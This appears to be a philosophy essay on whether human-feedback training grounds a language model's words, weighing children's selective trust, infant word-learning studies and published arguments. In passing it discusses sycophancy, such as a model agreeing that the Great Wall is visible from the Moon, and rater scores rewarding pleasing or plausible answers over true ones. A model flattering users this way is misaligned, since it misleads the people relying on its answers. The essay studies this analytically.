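A defender of feedback can point out that children also learn to talk amid praise and correction, and nobody concludes that a child's word "dog" is about her father's approval. A critic can reply that children check what people tell them, whereas a model is trained on whatever score it gets.

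These two uses of the evidence conflict because the defender needs the child and the model to learn in the same way, while the critic needs them to learn differently. If a child's words are connected to things because she checks, her example doesn't show that the words of a model that doesn't check are connected to things too.

### How feedback could make a model's states about something

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give a detailed defence of feedback as a route to meaning. They ask whether a state inside a model can be about something, such as a dog, without a person interpreting it that way. They call this referential grounding and set two conditions for it.

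The state must carry information about dogs, as smoke carries information about fire. A text-trained model has no direct contact with dogs, but people who have met dogs wrote its training text, and the patterns in that text partly reflect what dogs are like. Most people know of enriched uranium only through a similar chain of testimony, and their term "enriched uranium" still refers to it.

Carrying information about something isn't enough for a state to represent it, because every effect carries some information about its cause. The state must also have the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière use "function" in a technical sense from the philosophy of biology, in which a thing's function is the past effect that explains why the thing still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, since hearts exist today because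 earlier hearts pumped. Learning can also create functions, by keeping whatever has worked. Functions make error possible, since a state whose function is to indicate dogs is wrong when it responds to a fox.

They argue that training on preferences can supply such functions. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers only on truthfulness. Training then strengthens whatever inside the model helped it give the more truthful answer.

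Suppose a model has two internal states that affect which city it names as a country's capital. The first depends on where the government sits, and the second on which city people write about most. Both lead to "Paris" for France, but for Australia the first leads to "Canberra" and the second to "Sydney". If the judges prefer "Canberra", training strengthens the first state, and on this theory carrying information about seats of government becomes its function.

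The judges, however, can reward only answers they believe are correct. If they are right about 90 capitals out of 100, a state that always tracked the truth would win their approval 10 fewer times than one that tracked their beliefs. A critic could therefore say that training favours opinion over fact. Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about the exact content of a state are misguided in a scientific theory, but this dismisses a real difficulty rather quickly. A better answer is that people's opinions about capitals depend largely on which cities are the capitals, so a state that tracks those opinions is still connected to the cities, though less directly.

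Coelho Mollo and Millière also question whether pre-training connects words only with other words. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Its internal activity encoded which squares were the player's own, the opponent's or empty. When researchers changed the encoding of one square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière put less weight on this argument because ordinary text doesn't follow strict rules as a game does.

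They accept an odd consequence of their theory. If an untrained model happened to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, it would give the same answers, but its states would be about nothing because it would have no history of selection. A model's answers therefore can't show whether its words are grounded.

### The frog, the Mars settlers and the ant

Cojocariu agrees that answers can't settle the question, but draws a different lesson. Theories of this kind became credible by explaining animals such as frogs. A frog whose eyes respond to shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so flies help to select the frog's visual system. In RLHF, a person compares text with her beliefs, and the training procedure receives a number. Cojocariu concludes that training selects a model for producing suitable language, not for coping with the world.

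In one of Cojocariu's examples, settlers take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their language soon changes because going outside can now kill them, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until it is trained on text written on Mars.

The example is weaker than it looks. A friend on Earth might give the same bad advice in a letter, and she would still mean outside by "outside". Feedback could also correct the model before anyone wrote a new body of text, since settlers would presumably rate deadly advice poorly. But the model depends on people to notice the change, whereas a settler can look at the pressure gauge.

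More fundamentally, Cojocariu claims that grounding requires experience. A child knows cats by seeing, touching and caring about them before she learns the word, which then attaches to that experience. If this is right, no amount of accurate feedback could ground a text-trained model's words. But the child's words would then be grounded by her encounters with cats, not by her ability to choose between speakers.

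Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, attribute the problem to a lack of intentions. They argue that all words need intentions of some kind to fix their meaning, though the speaker needn't be able to put those intentions into words. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", for example, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. On their account, a language model has no such intentions, so its sentences are like an ant's trail that happens to spell out English. Readers supply what they call "ersatz meaning", and can learn true things that way. They hold that human feedback only helps to determine which continuation counts as correct.

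One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the first step of processing. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that models then represent words according to their context, so a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket can produce different internal states for "bat". A different internal state isn't yet an intention, but it could help explain the model's choice of word, as Sita's concept helps explain hers.

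Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* text had the same statistics as English text, a model would learn the same thing from both. This is a good objection to the view that word patterns alone determine meaning. It works less well against an appeal to feedback, because speakers of English* would approve of different sentences unless the change of meaning happened to leave every true sentence true.

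### A speaker to judge, or a score to absorb

None of these arguments depends on how children choose between speakers, so the experiments are relevant here only if they add a separate point. A child who hears one woman say "fep" and another say "riff" can believe either of them or neither. In RLHF, the model can't accept or reject a score in this way, because the training procedure uses the score to adjust the numbers inside the model before the model produces its next answer.

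The score also leaves out why an answer won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists accuracy, relevance, politeness and honesty about uncertainty among the things people want from a helpful answer, and one number has to represent them all. A child learns something different from "Yes, that's a dog" than from "What a lovely voice". But if accuracy and charm get the same score, training pushes the model equally towards both.

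The two-informant task isn't an example of learning from a reward, so neither the defender nor the critic can use it as one. Praise for the child's own words is closer to a reward, and Brown and Hanlon found that parents of toddlers mostly give it for true statements. Preschoolers can also discount a teacher who praises everything, but a child who does this is still judging someone else's statement.

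The best reply is that the checking doesn't have to happen inside the model. Developers could give raters some questions with known answers, and then trust each rater according to her record. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers answer A, and the others prefer answer B. A majority vote would reward B. If the raters make their mistakes independently and the answers started out equally likely to be right, the odds in favour of A are

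9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) = 4,

so A has an 80% chance of being the right one. A training process that used these weights would be selective in much the way that four-year-olds are. The developers would be doing the checking, however, and the model would have no more say in it than before.

Models can also track a forecaster's record given in a prompt, so the critic is wrong to say that models can't be selective listeners. But ordinary RLHF doesn't use that ability when it adjusts the model.

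### Which comes first, the word or the doubt?

A child can notice that "ball" is the wrong name for a shoe only if she already knows what "ball" or "shoe" means. She can't have learned her first words by checking speakers against words she knew, so she must have learned them some other way, even if selective trust helps her later.

Infants may know some words by 6 to 9 months of age. In *At 6-9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, Bergelson and Swingley (2012) showed infants pairs of pictures, such as a banana and some hair. The infants looked longer at the banana when they heard "banana" than when they heard "hair". Bergelson and Swingley conclude that infants this young either already understand what adults intend to refer to or can learn words before they understand this.

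A later experiment makes the timing less certain. Kartushina and Mayor (2019), in *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?*, tested 50 infants with a similar method. In the preregistered analyses, the infants showed no understanding of the words. In exploratory analyses, they showed some signs of it at eight to nine months, but not earlier.

Kartushina and Mayor also noticed that the words in six of the eight original pairs differed a good deal in how often adults say them to children. In a large sample of such speech, "hair" occurred 3,699 times and "banana" 907 times. An infant could look the right way by matching common sounds with common sights, without knowing what either word means. The pairs with the largest differences in frequency tended to give the strongest results (a correlation of 0.71), although eight pairs provide only rough evidence.

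Early word meanings are also vague. In another experiment that Kartushina and Mayor describe, 12-month-olds looked at a cookie as much when they heard "banana" as when they heard "cookie". By 18 months, infants looked at the cookie more when they heard "cookie".

Even if the later dates are right, understanding comes well before the kind of checking most of this research is about. Two-year-olds reject false names for things they can see, but those in Schmid and colleagues' study didn't choose between an accurate and an inaccurate speaker. Three-year-olds make that choice only under easy conditions.

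Someone who thinks vigilance comes first could reply that it needn't involve words. *Great apes are sensitive to prior reliability of an informant* describes an experiment by Chow, Poulin-Dubois and Lewis on vigilance without words. An adult expressed delight over a container in front of 14-month-olds. The container held a toy for some infants and was empty for others. When the adult later looked behind a barrier, infants who had seen her delighted by an empty container were less likely to crawl over and see what she was looking at. When the object was in front of the barrier, they followed her gaze as readily as the other infants did, so they weren't just avoiding her.

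Even eight-month-olds follow a reliable face's gaze more quickly, so infants may start checking people's reliability while they are learning their first words. This is the strongest argument that vigilance plays a part in learning those words, but nobody has shown that infants learn them only from people who have been reliable. The infants in these experiments also learned who was reliable by looking for the toy, so their access to objects came before their judgments of reliability.

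Researchers still disagree about how infants connect words with objects. *Meaning as mentalization* contrasts the classical view, that infants learn which sounds and sights go together, with the opposing view that they work out what the speaker intends. Some evidence suggests that association can teach a fair amount. *Parent‐Reported Relations Between Vocabulary and Motor Development in Infancy* describes a neural network that Vong and colleagues trained on video and sound recorded from one child's point of view between the ages of 6 and 25 months. It learned to connect several words with the right objects without a body, a record of who was reliable or anyone's approval.

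The timing of early word learning is a problem for defenders of feedback as well as for critics. Parents report that a typical eight-month-old understands eight or nine words. One child whose speech was recorded very thoroughly first said "spoon" at about 16 months. Adults can't approve of a child's use of a word until she says it, so praise for talking can't have given meaning to the words she understood before saying them.

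### What could play the part of the spoon?

Selective trust works because the child can see the spoon herself, whatever either woman says, and so can tell that one of them is wrong. A model also needs something independent of its raters if training is to do more than teach it to please them.

A model's training text is independent of its raters, because other people wrote it for other reasons. A rater may like the idea that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but many pages contradict it. Reading those pages is more like asking other people about a spoon than looking at it, and a hundred pages that copy one source count as only one report.

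Children don't always need to see an object to learn its name. Luchkina and Waxman (2025), in *Semantic priming supports infants’ ability to learn names of unseen objects*, showed and named several things of one kind, such as fruits, to 12- and 15-month-olds. The infants then heard a new word, "modi", for an object they couldn't see. Later they heard the word again and saw two unfamiliar objects. Northwestern University's *By 15 months infants begin to learn new words for objects* (2025) reports that the 15-month-olds could identify the right one. This weakens the idea that a child must see the thing each new word names. But unlike a text-trained model, the infants had seen related objects, which they used to work out the new word.

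Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that adding pictures solves the problem, at least for CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so they see no clear reason to think that its states acquired the function of tracking the things in the pictures. Their doubt concerns meaning, though, and a picture of a spoon is still useful to a model checking a written claim that the object is a duck.

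Robots divide in a similar way. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. The language model learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the body adds nothing to its grounding. Other systems, such as RT-2, train the model itself to turn what the camera sees into successful movements. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics as a more recent example. These systems come closest to the frog and the fly, because whether the robot drops a cup doesn't depend on a rater's approval.

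A computer can check whether a program works by running it. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes code, runs it against tests and uses the results to correct it, until the code passes or the model runs out of attempts. The model can read the results, as a child can look under the cup. When a developer uses a test only to calculate a reward, the result affects the model's training but the model can't consult it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) notes that rewards based on correctness require a known right answer, which rules out many of the questions people ask.

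Other developers try to check facts automatically. According to *EvidenceRL* (2026), human feedback often rewards plausible claims over verifiable ones, and an earlier study got better results from automatic factuality scores than from human labels. But most such methods reward only the final answer, so a model can be right for reasons that its evidence doesn't support.

Children and models differ more in which subjects they can check independently than in whether they can check anything. A child can check claims about spoons but not about germs or the shape of the Earth, while a model may be able to check programs and proofs but not claims about spoons.

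### A flatterer's words still mean something

When a six-year-old tells an artist that a bad drawing is lovely, she can please him only because "lovely" means lovely. Similarly, a model that agrees that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is wrong about the Wall, assuming its words have meaning, since a meaningless string of sounds can't be false.

Sycophancy is therefore poor evidence that a model's words lack grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about accuracy in general, arguing that a model that sometimes invents facts can still have states whose function is to track the world. Accuracy doesn't prove grounding either. Cojocariu compares a language model to a map drawn from other maps, which can be correct even if its maker has never visited the place. Experiments on selective trust measure whether a listener ends up with true beliefs, so they are relevant to the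 part of the approval objection about truth, but hardly to the part about meaning.

The critic can reply that meaning and truth aren't entirely separate. If everyone called every drawing lovely, the word would eventually become a polite noise, like "How do you do?" Similarly, under the theory of function, if raters rewarded pleasing answers regardless of whether they were true, their feedback couldn't give a model's states the function of tracking facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that preference training grounds a model's states only in subjects where the training emphasised accuracy. Feedback might then help ground a model's states about capital cities, but not its states about whether a user's sister was being unreasonable.

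This reply is fair, but a word can keep its meaning even when people misapply it far too often for listeners to rely on it. Suppose half of all drawings are good, and people call all the good ones and 80% of the bad ones lovely. Hearing "lovely" then raises the chance that a drawing is good from 50% to only about 56% (1 ÷ 1.8). The word is nearly useless for judging drawings, but people still use it more often for good ones, and someone who calls a scribble lovely is still exaggerating.

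### The version that survives

The remaining argument is about truth. A learner can receive approval for falsehoods as well as truths and still become sensitive to the difference, as long as something besides approval can expose the falsehoods. Preschoolers who prefer the accurate speaker, or discount the teacher who praises everything, are counterexamples to the claim that a social setting full of approval must produce a learner who cares only about approval. But they don't show that a particular model is sensitive to truth, because that depends on what its raters could check and what else went into its training.

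The critic can also keep a contrast between children and models, as long as it is about how they are trained. A child can come to distrust the person praising her, but a model in ordinary RLHF can't discount its raters' scores while those scores are changing it. Someone else has to check whether the raters are reliable.

The objection's conclusion should then be that feedback ties a model's words to the facts to the extent that people's approval depends on the facts. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with raters who can look up the answers and one with raters who can't. The copies might well mean the same things by their words but differ in how often they tell the truth.
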